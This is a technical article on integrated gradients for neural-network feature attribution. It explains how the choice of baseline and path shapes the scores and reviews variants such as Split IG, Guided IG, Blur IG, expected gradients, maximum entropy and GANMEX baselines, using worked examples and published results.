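# Integrated gradients with other baselines and paths: expected, blur, guided and discretized variants

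## What does integrated gradients compute, and where do the baseline and the path enter?

Integrated gradients (IG) explains a single prediction of a neural network. It gives each feature of the input (a pixel of an image, a word of a sentence, a column of a medical record) a signed score, called an attribution, for its share in the network's output. A positive attribution means that the feature raised the output relative to a reference input, and a negative one means that the feature lowered it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, still describe it as the most widely used member of its family.

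People compute attributions mostly to find out what a network relies on. Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina, and the large attributions fell on a few spots that appeared to be lesions. In a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, they found that the name "charles" had become a cue for yes/no questions. In a chemistry network, several atoms with different neighbours received identical attributions, which led them to a flaw in its architecture.

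IG needs a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the baseline by observing that when people blame a cause for an outcome, they compare the outcome with what would have happened without that cause. The researchers mostly used an all-black picture for images, and they used a vector of zeros for text. IG also needs a path, a continuous series of intermediate inputs from the baseline to the actual input, and it uses a straight line.

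### Where the plain gradient fails

In a linear model, the output is a weighted sum of the features, so each weight times its feature's value is exactly what that feature added. A neural network has no single weight per feature. The nearest equivalent is the gradient, whose partial derivatives each give the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Multiplying each partial derivative by its feature's value was therefore a reasonable first attempt at attribution.

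The gradient fails as a measure of a feature's contribution when the output is flat around the input. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into 0. The function rises with slope 1 from $f(0) = 0$ to $f(1) = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so the gradient gives $x$ no credit, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

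This flatness is called saturation, and it is common in real networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) illustrates it with an image classifier. As a picture of a goldfinch brightens from black to full intensity, the score for the correct class rises early and then hardly changes, because the bird is still easy to recognize when the picture is slightly dimmer.

IG uses the average slope along the path from the baseline to the input, instead of the slope at the input. Between the baseline 0 and the input 2, the slope of $f$ is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives 1, which is the full change in the output.

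### The formula and its computation

Let $F$ be the function that the network computes (a single number, such as the score for one class), $x$ the input and $x'$ the baseline. The attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The number $\alpha$ marks the position on the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average partial derivative with respect to feature $i$ along the line, and the factor in front is the change in feature $i$ from the baseline to the input. A feature with the same value in both therefore gets zero attribution, however heavily the network depends on it.

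For a real network the integral has no practical exact solution, so software replaces it with a Riemann sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Each point requires one gradient computation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximate the integral to within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because its output was highly nonlinear.

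To tell whether $m$ is large enough, they recommend comparing the sum of the attributions with $F(x) - F(x')$, which takes two runs of the network to compute. For the exact integral the two are equal, a property called completeness. If they are far apart, a larger $m$ is needed. On the one-variable function above, where the correct total is 1, a single step evaluates the slope only at $x = 2$ and returns 0, which is the failure IG was meant to fix. Ten steps return 0.8 and a hundred return 0.98 (taking the slope at the kink as 0). *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020) therefore states that IG's formal guarantees hold only in the limit of infinitely many steps. Because the check compares only totals, it can miss errors in individual scores that cancel, such as +0.3 on one pixel and −0.3 on another.

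### Other paths, and the axioms

Nothing in this construction depends on the line being straight. Let $\gamma(\alpha)$ be any smooth path with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$. Then

$$a_i^{\gamma}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\,\gamma_i'(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

is also an attribution for feature $i$, with $\gamma_i'(\alpha)$ as the speed at which that feature is moving at the moment. Methods of this form are path methods. On the straight line every feature moves at the constant speed $x_i - x'_i$, which comes out in front of the integral and leaves the IG formula.

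Completeness holds for all of them because of the chain rule. At any point on the path, each feature's partial derivative times its speed along the path, summed over the features, equals the rate at which the output is changing. Integrating this rate from start to finish gives the total change, $F(x) - F(x')$.

Why should a formal property of this kind carry any weight? Sundararajan and colleagues had found that no empirical test they could think of separated a misbehaving attribution method from a misbehaving model, or from artefacts of altering the data. So they turned to axioms, conditions that a sensible method ought to meet whatever the network. The ones that matter here are these:

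- Completeness: the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions, with the same weights.
- Dummy: a feature on which the function does not depend gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however different their internals.
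- Symmetry: two features that are interchangeable in the function, and equal in both the input and the baseline, get equal attributions.

All of these properties except symmetry hold for every path chosen without regard to the model. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line because they held it to be the only path that satisfies symmetry. However, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports later counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims.

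### One function, several answers

Completeness is a weak condition because it gives only one equation, with one unknown score per feature, and infinitely many sets of scores satisfy it (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*). For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, it fixes only the total of the 10,000 scores.

A simple example is $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The output goes from 0 to 1, so the two features share one unit of credit. The partial derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, and with respect to $x_2$ it is $x_1$. On the straight line from the baseline to the input, both features equal $\alpha$, so each receives $\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = 1/2$.

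Another path changes the features one at a time. If $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1 first, $x_2$ is still 0, so the partial derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 0 throughout and $x_1$ receives an attribution of 0. Then $x_2$ changes with $x_1$ already at 1, and receives an attribution of 1. If $x_2$ changes first, the attributions are reversed. The feature that changes last receives all the attribution because the product stays at 0 until both features are nonzero.

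Changing the baseline also changes the attributions, even if the path stays straight. From the baseline (0, 1), the output again rises from 0 to 1, but only $x_1$ changes along the path, so it receives all the attribution.

| Baseline | Path | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | straight line | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
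| (0, 0) | $x_2$ first, then $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | straight line | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Curved paths give values in between. If we draw the path in a square with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis and $x_2$ on the vertical, the attribution of $x_1$ for this function is the area under the path, and the attribution of $x_2$ is the rest of the square. The path $(\alpha, \alpha^3)$ gives 1/4 and 3/4. If the path may leave the square, scores can fall below 0 or above 1. A path that goes up to (0, 2), across to (1, 2) and down to (1, 1) gives $x_1$ a score of 2 and $x_2$ a score of −1, which still add up to 1. This is one reason to prefer monotone paths, on which each feature moves from its baseline value to its input value without reversing.

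Symmetry rules out the one-at-a-time paths from (0, 0), since the two features are interchangeable there and should receive equal shares. It doesn't apply to the baseline (0, 1), where the features start from different values. Sarpong and Commey, who work through the mirror-image case with baseline (1, 0), conclude that both attributions are valid relative to their baselines because they reflect different comparisons. That seems right for baselines, but the same reasoning is harder to apply to paths, since every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) compares the same two points.

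One could also average over the orders, which is the Shapley–Shubik method. Like IG, which economists call the Aumann–Shapley method, it comes from the economics of cost sharing. For the product above, averaging the two orders gives 1/2 each, the same as IG. The two methods differ for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). On the straight line $x_1$ is always the smaller, so IG gives it the full unit, while averaging gives 1/2 each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, concede that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. Their practical objections to averaging were the computation it requires, with $n!$ possible orders for $n$ features, and its use of odd mixtures of baseline and input, which may resemble nothing in the training data.

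The path affects the scores only where features interact. If $F$ is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, the partial derivative for a feature depends on that feature alone. Every path then gives the feature the same score, which is its function's value at the input minus its value at the baseline. The score still depends on the baseline. Deep networks, however, have many interactions between features, like the term $x_1 x_2$, and these make the scores depend on the path too.

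### Three complaints and the variants they produced

The first problem with the straight-line path is that, although IG deals with saturation around the input, the path may run through a long region where the output hardly changes. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) plots a classifier's score for "harvester" as the image changes from plain grey to the photograph, and almost all of the rise comes in the first third of the path. A flat stretch adds nothing to the attribution when there is only one feature, but with many features it can add a great deal, because the output stays flat whenever their contributions cancel. If two pixels brighten by the same amount, one with a partial derivative of +5 and the other of −5, the output stays the same while one pixel accumulates positive attribution and the other negative. Miglani and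 colleagues found that saturated stretches often contribute more to the attributions than the rest of the path, and proposed Split IG, which stops integrating once the output has covered a set share of its total change.

In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) also tried to reduce the speckled noise that IG leaves on irrelevant parts of an image, but they did so by changing the path. At each step, Guided IG moves only the features with the smallest absolute partial derivatives, for example the lowest tenth, and leaves the others for later. The path therefore depends on the model as well as the two endpoints, which makes Guided IG an adaptive path method. According to *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), a later method, IG², follows steeper gradients to avoid saturation, which appears to be the opposite of how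 Guided IG chooses its path.

A separate complaint is that the choice of baseline is arbitrary. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts having to choose one as a possible advantage, since the choice makes explicit which question the attribution answers, but few kinds of data come with one obvious question. With a black baseline, black pixels get no attribution even when the object is black, because they match the baseline. In response, Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) proposed expected gradients in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. This method averages IG over many baselines drawn from the data. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, wanted to avoid choosing a baseline at all. Their Blur IG starts from a fully blurred version of the input and gradually sharpens it, so it changes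 both the baseline and the path. They also wanted to keep the path from creating shapes that the original image does not contain. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) still lists dependence on the baseline as the most notable practical limitation of IG.

The remaining complaint is that intermediate points on the path can be unrealistic. A half-bright photograph is still recognisable, but the problem is worse for text. A language model receives each word as an embedding, a long vector of numbers, and a point halfway between the embedding of "good" and the baseline usually does not correspond to any word. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, argue that gradients at such points are unreliable because the model learned only from real word embeddings. Their method, discretized integrated gradients, bends the path so that its points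 lie close to the embeddings of actual words. A realistic baseline alone would not solve the problem, because a straight line between two physically possible states of the atmosphere, for example, can still cross states with no physical meaning. For images, Enhanced IG and Manifold IG keep the path within the latent space of a generative model, so its points correspond to images the model can produce.

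## Why is a black or zero baseline arbitrary, and which single baselines replace it?

The IG formula contains the factor $x_i - x'_i$, so a feature that equals its baseline value gets no attribution. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee give two cases where this is a problem. In a photograph of a killer whale, IG with a black baseline gives no attribution to the black parts of the animal. In a model that predicts risk from medical records, an all-zero baseline sets blood sugar to 0, a level that would be fatal. IG would then give no attribution to a patient's blood sugar of 0, even if the model had correctly learned that very low values are dangerous.

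The zero baseline distorts the scores of other patients too. Suppose blood sugar adds 1 to the risk score at a level of 0, nothing at a healthy 90, and 0.5 at a diabetic 250, and doesn't interact with the other features. IG then scores blood sugar as its effect at the patient's level minus its effect at the baseline. With a baseline of 0, the diabetic patient gets −0.5, so high blood sugar appears to lower the risk, because IG is comparing it with a blood sugar of 0, a comparison no doctor would make. With a baseline of 90, the diabetic patient gets +0.5 and the patient at 0 gets +1.

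Sturmfels and colleagues point out that this blindness follows from the definition of a baseline, since an absent feature should get no credit. That works for a black background but not for the whale, whose black pixels are part of the object. IG gives no credit to either because both match the baseline. Any other constant colour has the same problem with objects of that colour.

The meaning of zero also depends on how the data are encoded. Zero degrees is a different temperature in Celsius than in Fahrenheit, and image networks usually receive rescaled pixels. In *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022), the pixels of handwritten digits run from −0.42 to 2.82, so an all-zero image is dark grey, not black. Tan also repeated a test by Kindermans and colleagues, who add a constant to every pixel and adjust the network's first layer so that its outputs stay the same. IG's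 attributions change if the baseline stays at zero, but not if the baseline moves by the same constant. Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline "often pathological" because its scores mix a pixel's importance to the model with its distance from zero.

### Three meanings of a baseline

Researchers have used "baseline" to mean at least three things: an input from which the features are absent, an input that carries no useful information, and an input on which the network's output is neutral. A black image fits all three definitions, since it contains no object, gives no information about which object to expect, and gets a score near zero for most classes from an ordinary image classifier. But an input that fits one definition often doesn't fit the others.

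Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the baseline has a score near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the whole output. They also ask that the baseline contain no signal at all, because a near-zero score doesn't guarantee this. For example, someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero. If that photograph were the baseline, the attributions for an elephant photograph would partly reflect the microscope. A black image and random noise both meet the no-signal requirement.

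The absence of a signal also differs from a lack of information. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) uses two baselines for networks that detect depression from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. One is a flat line at zero, which represents no signal. The other is random noise that matches the mean and variance of the training data but lacks a recording's patterns over time. For text, the all-zero embedding is not a valid input to the network, but Sundararajan and colleagues defend it as a baseline. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero is the limit of unimportance and in that sense uninformative.

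Tan adds that a baseline can be uninformative to people, to the model, or relative to the data, and that most baselines are chosen only to be uninformative to people. For a classifier that separates black images from white ones, a black image is as informative as an input can be.

Even "neutral output" can mean either a score near zero or a score at which the network is undecided. If the network's only output is the probability of a tumour, no baseline can meet both conditions, because a score near zero means the network is confident that there is no tumour, while an undecided network gives 0.5. For a scan that scores 0.98, the attributions sum to about 0.98 with the near-zero baseline and 0.48 with the undecided one.

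### Replacements that change the pixels

The simplest replacements avoid a fixed colour, and Sturmfels and colleagues compare four of them. Their maximum distance baseline sets each pixel to whichever end of the valid range is farther from its original value, so no pixel can equal its baseline value. However, this baseline resembles a high-contrast negative of the input and still shows the object's outlines, so it hardly represents missing information.

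It also gives similar pixels opposite baselines. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.4 has a baseline of 1 and a pixel at 0.6 has a baseline of 0. The table gives the factor $x_i - x'_i$ for several brightness values. In a linear model, the attribution is this factor times the pixel's weight.

| Pixel brightness | Black baseline | White baseline | Maximum distance | Black and white averaged |
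|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last column shows another remedy, which runs IG once from black and once from white and averages the two results. Black pixels now get a score from the white run, and white pixels from the black run. In a linear model, though, the average is exactly what a single mid-grey baseline would give, so mid-grey pixels now score zero. In a real network, the two runs pass through different images, so their contributions to a grey pixel need not cancel exactly, but they still have opposite signs whenever the average derivatives have the same sign. Sturmfels and colleagues raise the more basic objection that averaging over constant colours leaves open which colours to choose and why.

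A blurred baseline replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. People readily understand the lost detail as missing information, and the baseline doesn't penalize any particular colour. Unlike Blur IG, this method keeps the straight path. But a pixel that resembles its neighbours also resembles its baseline, so IG gives little credit to evenly coloured areas and a lot to edges. This can mislead us about what the network has learned. In *GANMEX*, Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) examined a classifier that separates apples from oranges. They expected it to use colour rather than shape, since both fruits are round. With a blurred baseline, the attributions tended to follow the edges of the fruit, which suggested that the classifier relied on shape.

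A uniform noise baseline gives each pixel a random value from the valid range. No colour is at a systematic disadvantage, but some pixels land close to their baseline values by chance. A grey pixel of intermediate brightness has a one in ten chance of a baseline value that differs from its own by less than 5% of the range. In a greyscale image of 100 by 100 such pixels, the baseline would suppress the attributions of about 1,000, and a new draw would suppress others.

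"Gaussian noise" refers to two different baselines. The EEG work centres the noise on the mean of the training data. Sturmfels and colleagues centre it on the input itself, so their baseline is a grainy copy of the image, clipped to the valid range. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ is then the noise with its sign reversed, so in a single draw the sign of each pixel's factor is nearly random. If there is little noise, the object also stays visible in the baseline, which therefore removes little information. Averaging over many random baselines reduces the dependence on a single draw, but it requires choosing a distribution instead of a baseline.

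The average of the training data is another common baseline. It is usually closer to real data than a black image, but Sarpong and Commey note that it can still be highly atypical. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which studies microscope slides of tissue, reports that the average also often leans towards the dominant class.

### Baselines that depend on the model

Tan looks for the input about which the network is least certain. Let $p_1, \dots, p_C$ be the probabilities that the network gives to the $C$ classes. The maximum entropy baseline is the input that maximizes

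$$H = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log p_c ,$$

which is largest when all the probabilities are equal. An optimization procedure finds it by adjusting the pixels step by step, once for each network, and the same baseline then serves every input.

Tan first tested the idea on small artificial tabular datasets in which only certain features determined the label, so the correct attributions were known. Among baselines with one value for all features, those with the highest entropy gave attributions closest to the correct ones. The correct attributions for handwritten digits aren't known, so Tan used a weighted vote of many attribution methods, including IG, as the reference. The best baselines again lay near the entropy peak, though the pattern was less clear.

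The comparison with other baselines was more mixed. Tan replaced the pixels that had positive attributions and measured how much less certain the network became, so higher scores are better. On a fully connected network, the maximum entropy baseline scored 0.321 on average, against 0.272 for the zero baseline. On a convolutional network, it scored 0.511, against 0.531 for the zero baseline. A version of it restricted to a single grey value did best on that network, at 0.542. The maximum distance baseline came last of the eleven on both networks.

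These scores probably favour Tan's method, because the test fills the removed pixels with values from the maximum entropy baseline. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that the replacement value matters even for a linear model. If the removed pixels are set to zero, IG is among the methods with the best possible score on a deletion test, but if they are replaced with uniform noise, different methods are best.

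The definition also doesn't generally pick out a single baseline. Equal probabilities for ten classes impose nine conditions, but a digit image has 784 pixels, so in general a great many images satisfy them. Which one becomes the baseline depends on where the optimization starts. The formula doesn't require the result to look like an image or to be free of signal, so the worry about the altered microscope applies here too.

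Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, also want a baseline where the network's output favors no class. They place it on the decision boundary, where a two-class network gives both classes a probability of 0.5. They require it to lie within the region that the data occupy, because the network has learned nothing reliable elsewhere, and to be the closest such point to the input. A path from a more distant point may cross the boundary again, and the gradients from that crossing then mix with the rest.

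Informed Baseline Search starts from a data point and checks which class the network predicts. It then moves towards a randomly chosen example of the other class, taking smaller steps as the probability approaches 0.5, and repeats this until it reaches the decision boundary. The user runs the search many times and takes the nearest result.

The evidence comes entirely from synthetic data with two classes: three sets with two or three features, and 2,500 simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 pixels carried information. The search found the same boundary as an exact method on the two-feature sets. Morasso and colleagues compare the attributions using plots. The nearest boundary point gave only positive attributions, while other baselines gave both positive and negative ones, and the researchers consider the all-positive attributions more accurate.

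I doubt that this follows, and a linear classifier shows why.

Suppose a classifier's probability depends only on a weighted sum of the features, with weights $w_i$. The shortest path to its decision boundary changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so $x_i - x'_i$ is proportional to $w_i$. The partial derivative is also proportional to $w_i$, so the attribution is proportional to $w_i^2$ and is never negative. The geometry therefore guarantees that no feature counts against the predicted class, whether or not the explanation is good. The proportions are also the same for every input, so a patient at risk because of age and another at risk because of blood pressure would get the same division of credit. Morasso and colleagues recommend examining $x_i - x'_i$ and the gradient separately to recover the direction of each effect.

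Other researchers take the baseline from a different class altogether. Shih and colleagues want to explain why a network chose one class over a specific alternative, such as apple over orange. One could apply IG to the difference between the two class scores, but with a zero baseline the score for "orange" will probably stay near zero all the way from the black image to the apple, and so add almost nothing. Their baseline is the closest realistic image that the classifier assigns to the alternative class $t$:

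$$\arg\min_{\tilde{x}} \big( \lVert x - \tilde{x} \rVert - \log R(\tilde{x}) - \log S_t(\tilde{x}) \big),$$

where $R$ is the probability that the image is realistic and $S_t$ is the classifier's probability for class $t$. They approximate it with a generative adversarial network, which trains an image generator against a second network that learns to tell its images from real ones. To explain why a digit is a 0 and not a 6, the ideal baseline keeps the C-shaped stroke that the two share, erases the top right and completes the lower loop.

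The GANMEX paper tested its baselines on images of objects pasted onto background scenes, with each combination treated as a class. This shows where the attributions should fall: on the object if two classes share the scene, and on the scene if they share the object. The test divided the average attribution in the shared area by the average in the area that differed, so lower is better. When only the object differed, the ratio fell from 0.711 with a zero baseline to 0.459 with GANMEX. When only the scene differed, it fell from 2.440 to 1.027. That is a large improvement, but a ratio of about 1 means that the attributions were still no denser on the scene than on the object.

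By design, features that the input and the baseline share get no attribution. If the baseline for an apple is an orange, roundness gets none, even if the network uses roundness to rule out a banana. The method also requires training a generator for each classifier, and its quality depends on the number of classes and the images available for each. Using a real image of the other class as the baseline avoids this training. For example, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* samples patches from tumour-free slides as the baseline for slides with tumours. But Shih and colleagues found that even the nearest training image is often far from the input, and that its own features sometimes appear in the attributions.

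### An argument for keeping the black image

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject the search for a neutral output. They work with DETR, a network that detects objects in an image and returns box coordinates and a class score for each. DETR returns boxes and scores even for a black image. No coordinate value means "nothing", and finding an input that produces a chosen output is close to impossible. So they define the baseline by its input alone. Any image can serve, provided the user reads the attributions as explaining the difference between the two outputs in terms of the difference between the two inputs. Their default is the all-zero image, because they hold that people and networks both read pixel values relative to zero.

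The argument against requiring a neutral output is convincing for networks like DETR, but the argument for black is weaker because rescaling can give black a value other than zero. The experiments don't help to decide whether black is the right baseline, since they used an all-zero image throughout. They measured the gap between the sum of the attributions and the actual change in output, on 1,194 photographs for DETR and 5,000 for an image classifier. The gaps were much smaller than with methods that take a single gradient step, but a small gap shows only that the numerical integration worked, so a blurred or white baseline could have produced one too.

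Their advice therefore contradicts that of Morasso and colleagues, who choose the baseline by the model's output on it and would exclude a black image that lies outside the data. Neither paper tests the other's choice on a task where the correct attributions are known.

### Compared with what?

One can also accept that attributions depend on the baseline and treat the choice of baseline as part of the question. A car's speed, as Cui and Fan observe, is always relative to something, and that doesn't make the measurement flawed. On this view, the result for the whale with a black baseline was correct. The whale's black skin contributed nothing to the difference between the photograph and a black image, because the two images were the same there. Measuring the skin's contribution requires a different baseline.

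This defence works well where people already make a particular comparison. A doctor compares blood sugar with a healthy level, and a pathologist compares a tumour with healthy tissue. In such cases, the doctor or pathologist should choose the baseline rather than leave it at the software's default.

It works less well for ordinary photographs. Someone who asks which pixels made a network answer "killer whale" has no alternative image in mind, so the question gives no reason to prefer a black, blurred or random image. A baseline can also make the comparison clear but be unsuitable for the model. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* warns about baselines such as an average state of the atmosphere that never occurs, for which the network has never had to produce an output.

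If an analyst tries several baselines and keeps the one whose heat map best covers the object, they have chosen the explanation that fits their expectations. The choice can change results substantially. On one image test in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, IG's score nearly doubles, from 0.156 to 0.304, when a blurred baseline replaces an all-zero one. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes another variant of IG, still describes the choice of baseline as a recurring practical challenge. Because attributions depend on the baseline, the analyst needs to choose it before looking at them and report it with them. A reader who doesn't know that the baseline was black may see no attribution on the whale's black skin and conclude that the network ignored it.

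## Why do flat stretches of the path dominate the result, and does down-weighting them help?

As the earlier example of two pixels with opposite slopes showed, the output can stay flat along part of the path while individual attributions keep growing. On the straight line, the output changes at the rate

$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

On a flat stretch the terms of this sum add up to nearly zero, but IG accumulates each of them separately.

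Sarpong and Commey describe saturation differently, as partial derivatives that stay close to zero over long stretches of the path. That kind of saturation would do IG little harm, since near-zero gradients add little to the integral. So it matters whether the gradients in real networks vanish on flat stretches or only cancel each other out.

### How much the flat part contributes

Miglani and colleagues measured this by splitting the path at $\alpha^*$, the first point where the output has covered a share $\psi$ of its total change. With $\psi = 90\%$, the attributions from the earlier part add up to 90% of the change in output, and those from the later part add up to 10%. The two sets of scores sum to ordinary IG, and Split IG keeps only the earlier set.

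They ran the test on 2,500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, with three networks, a zero baseline and 200 steps. The output they explained was the logit, the raw class score before the network converts its scores into probabilities. They compared the two parts with these measures:

- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared scores. It measures how large the scores are, whatever their signs.
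- Cosine similarity compares the patterns of two sets of scores and ignores their overall size. It is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones.
- ABPC, the area between perturbation curves, tests faithfulness to the model. The researchers set pixels to zero in steps of 10%, once from the highest-scoring down and once from the lowest-scoring up, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means a better ranking.
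- Sensitivity is the largest relative change in the attributions over ten slightly altered copies of the image. Lower is better.

| Measure, with the cut at 90% | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cut point $\alpha^*$ | 0.280 | 0.382 | 0.489 |
| L2 norm, later part divided by earlier | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| Cosine similarity, earlier and later part | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
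| Cosine similarity, earlier part and full IG | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity, later part and full IG | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| ABPC, earlier part (Split IG) | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| ABPC, later part | 0.157 | 0.088 | 0.081 |
| ABPC, full IG | 0.249 | 0.146 | 0.128 |
| Sensitivity, earlier part (Split IG) | 0.534 | 0.771 | 0.597 |
| Sensitivity, later part | 0.671 | 0.915 | 0.896 |
| Sensitivity, full IG | 0.571 | 0.807 | 0.712 |

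The gradients therefore cancel rather than vanish. The part of the path that accounts for a tenth of the change in output produces scores about twice as large as the rest, and the full IG map resembles the scores from that part more closely than those from the part where the output rises. With the cut moved to 99%, the last 1% of the change still produces scores 1.57 times as large as the first 99% for Inception-v3, and 1.05 times as large for ResNet-50. The ratio falls below 1 only for VGG-19, where it is 0.76.

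Miglani and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the length of the flat stretch: the gradient is largest where the output rises, but it stays well above zero afterwards, and the flat stretch is long. This explanation fits Inception-v3, where the later part covers 72% of the path on average. It fits VGG-19 less well, since the two parts there are almost equally long and the ratio is still 1.73, though a few images with a very early cut could be raising that average.

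Split IG's gains over full IG are consistent but modest. ABPC rises by 11% to 17%, and sensitivity falls by 5% to 16%. The later, flat part of the path still ranks pixels far better than an uninformative ordering, which would have an ABPC near zero. The later part's ABPC is more than half that of the earlier part on all three networks, so the flat stretch carries some information about the model.

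The influence of flat stretches also depends on which output is explained. Explaining the class probability $p$ instead of the logit multiplies the gradient by $p(1-p)$, leaving aside the terms for other classes. At $p = 0.99$ this factor is about 0.01, so most of the flat stretch's contribution disappears without any down-weighting. If the probability levels off at 0.6, the factor stays at 0.24, close to its maximum of 0.25, and the flat stretch counts almost as much as the rise.

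Split IG cuts the path at $\alpha^*$, which gives exactly the IG attributions of the intermediate image at $\alpha^*$, with the original baseline. For Inception-v3, that image has on average 28% of the photograph's contrast with the baseline. Using these attributions to explain the full photograph assumes that the network recognises it for the same reasons as the faint version. The low similarity between the attributions from the two parts of the path gives some reason to doubt this.

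### Flat stretches can contain real effects

Consider a function with two features,

$$F(x_1, x_2) = \min\big(1,\, 2(x_1 + x_2)\big) + 3(x_1 - x_2),$$

with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). On the straight line both features equal $\alpha$, so the second term is always zero. The output is $\min(1, 4\alpha)$, which rises to 1 at $\alpha = 0.25$ and then stays there.

Before $\alpha = 0.25$, the partial derivatives are $2 + 3 = 5$ for $x_1$ and $2 - 3 = -1$ for $x_2$, so the first quarter of the path adds 1.25 and −0.25 to their attributions. After that, the first term is constant, so the partial derivatives are 3 and −3, and the remaining three quarters add 2.25 and −2.25.

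| Part of the path | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.25 (rising) | 1.25 | −0.25 | 1 |
| $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 1 (flat) | 2.25 | −2.25 | 0 |
| Whole path (IG) | 3.5 | −2.5 | 1 |

The flat part contributes most of both scores, as it did in the three image networks, but here the large scores are correct. Setting only $x_1$ back to 0 lowers the output from 1 to −2, and setting only $x_2$ back to 0 raises it to 4. The features have strong and opposite effects, and the output is flat only because the straight line increases both at the same speed. Split IG with the cut at 0.25 would give scores of 1.25 and −0.25, which would hide most of this opposition.

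The flat stretch becomes misleading if we multiply the second term by a smooth switch that is close to 1 when $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 1.2 and 1.8, and 0 elsewhere. The output along the straight line is the same as before. Between $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.9$ the partial derivatives are again about 3 and −3, so IG adds roughly 0.9 to one score and subtracts 0.9 from the other. But the second term is now zero whenever each feature is either fully present or fully absent, and setting either feature back to 0 leaves the output at 1. The opposing scores come entirely from inputs where the features are only partly present. Leaving out the flat stretch gives each feature a sensible score of 0.5.

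The two functions produce the same output curve along the path, so a cut based on that curve treats them alike, discarding a real effect in the first and an artefact in the second. Whether down-weighting helps therefore depends on which case is more common in real networks. The ABPC results suggest that artefacts outweigh real effects in image classifiers, at least for ranking pixels.

### Weighting each point by the slope of the output

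A hard cut depends on the threshold, and it ignores flat stretches that come before the rise. Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, replace it with a continuous weight. They multiply the gradient at each point by the rate at which the output is changing there:

$$\mathrm{IDG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dF}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

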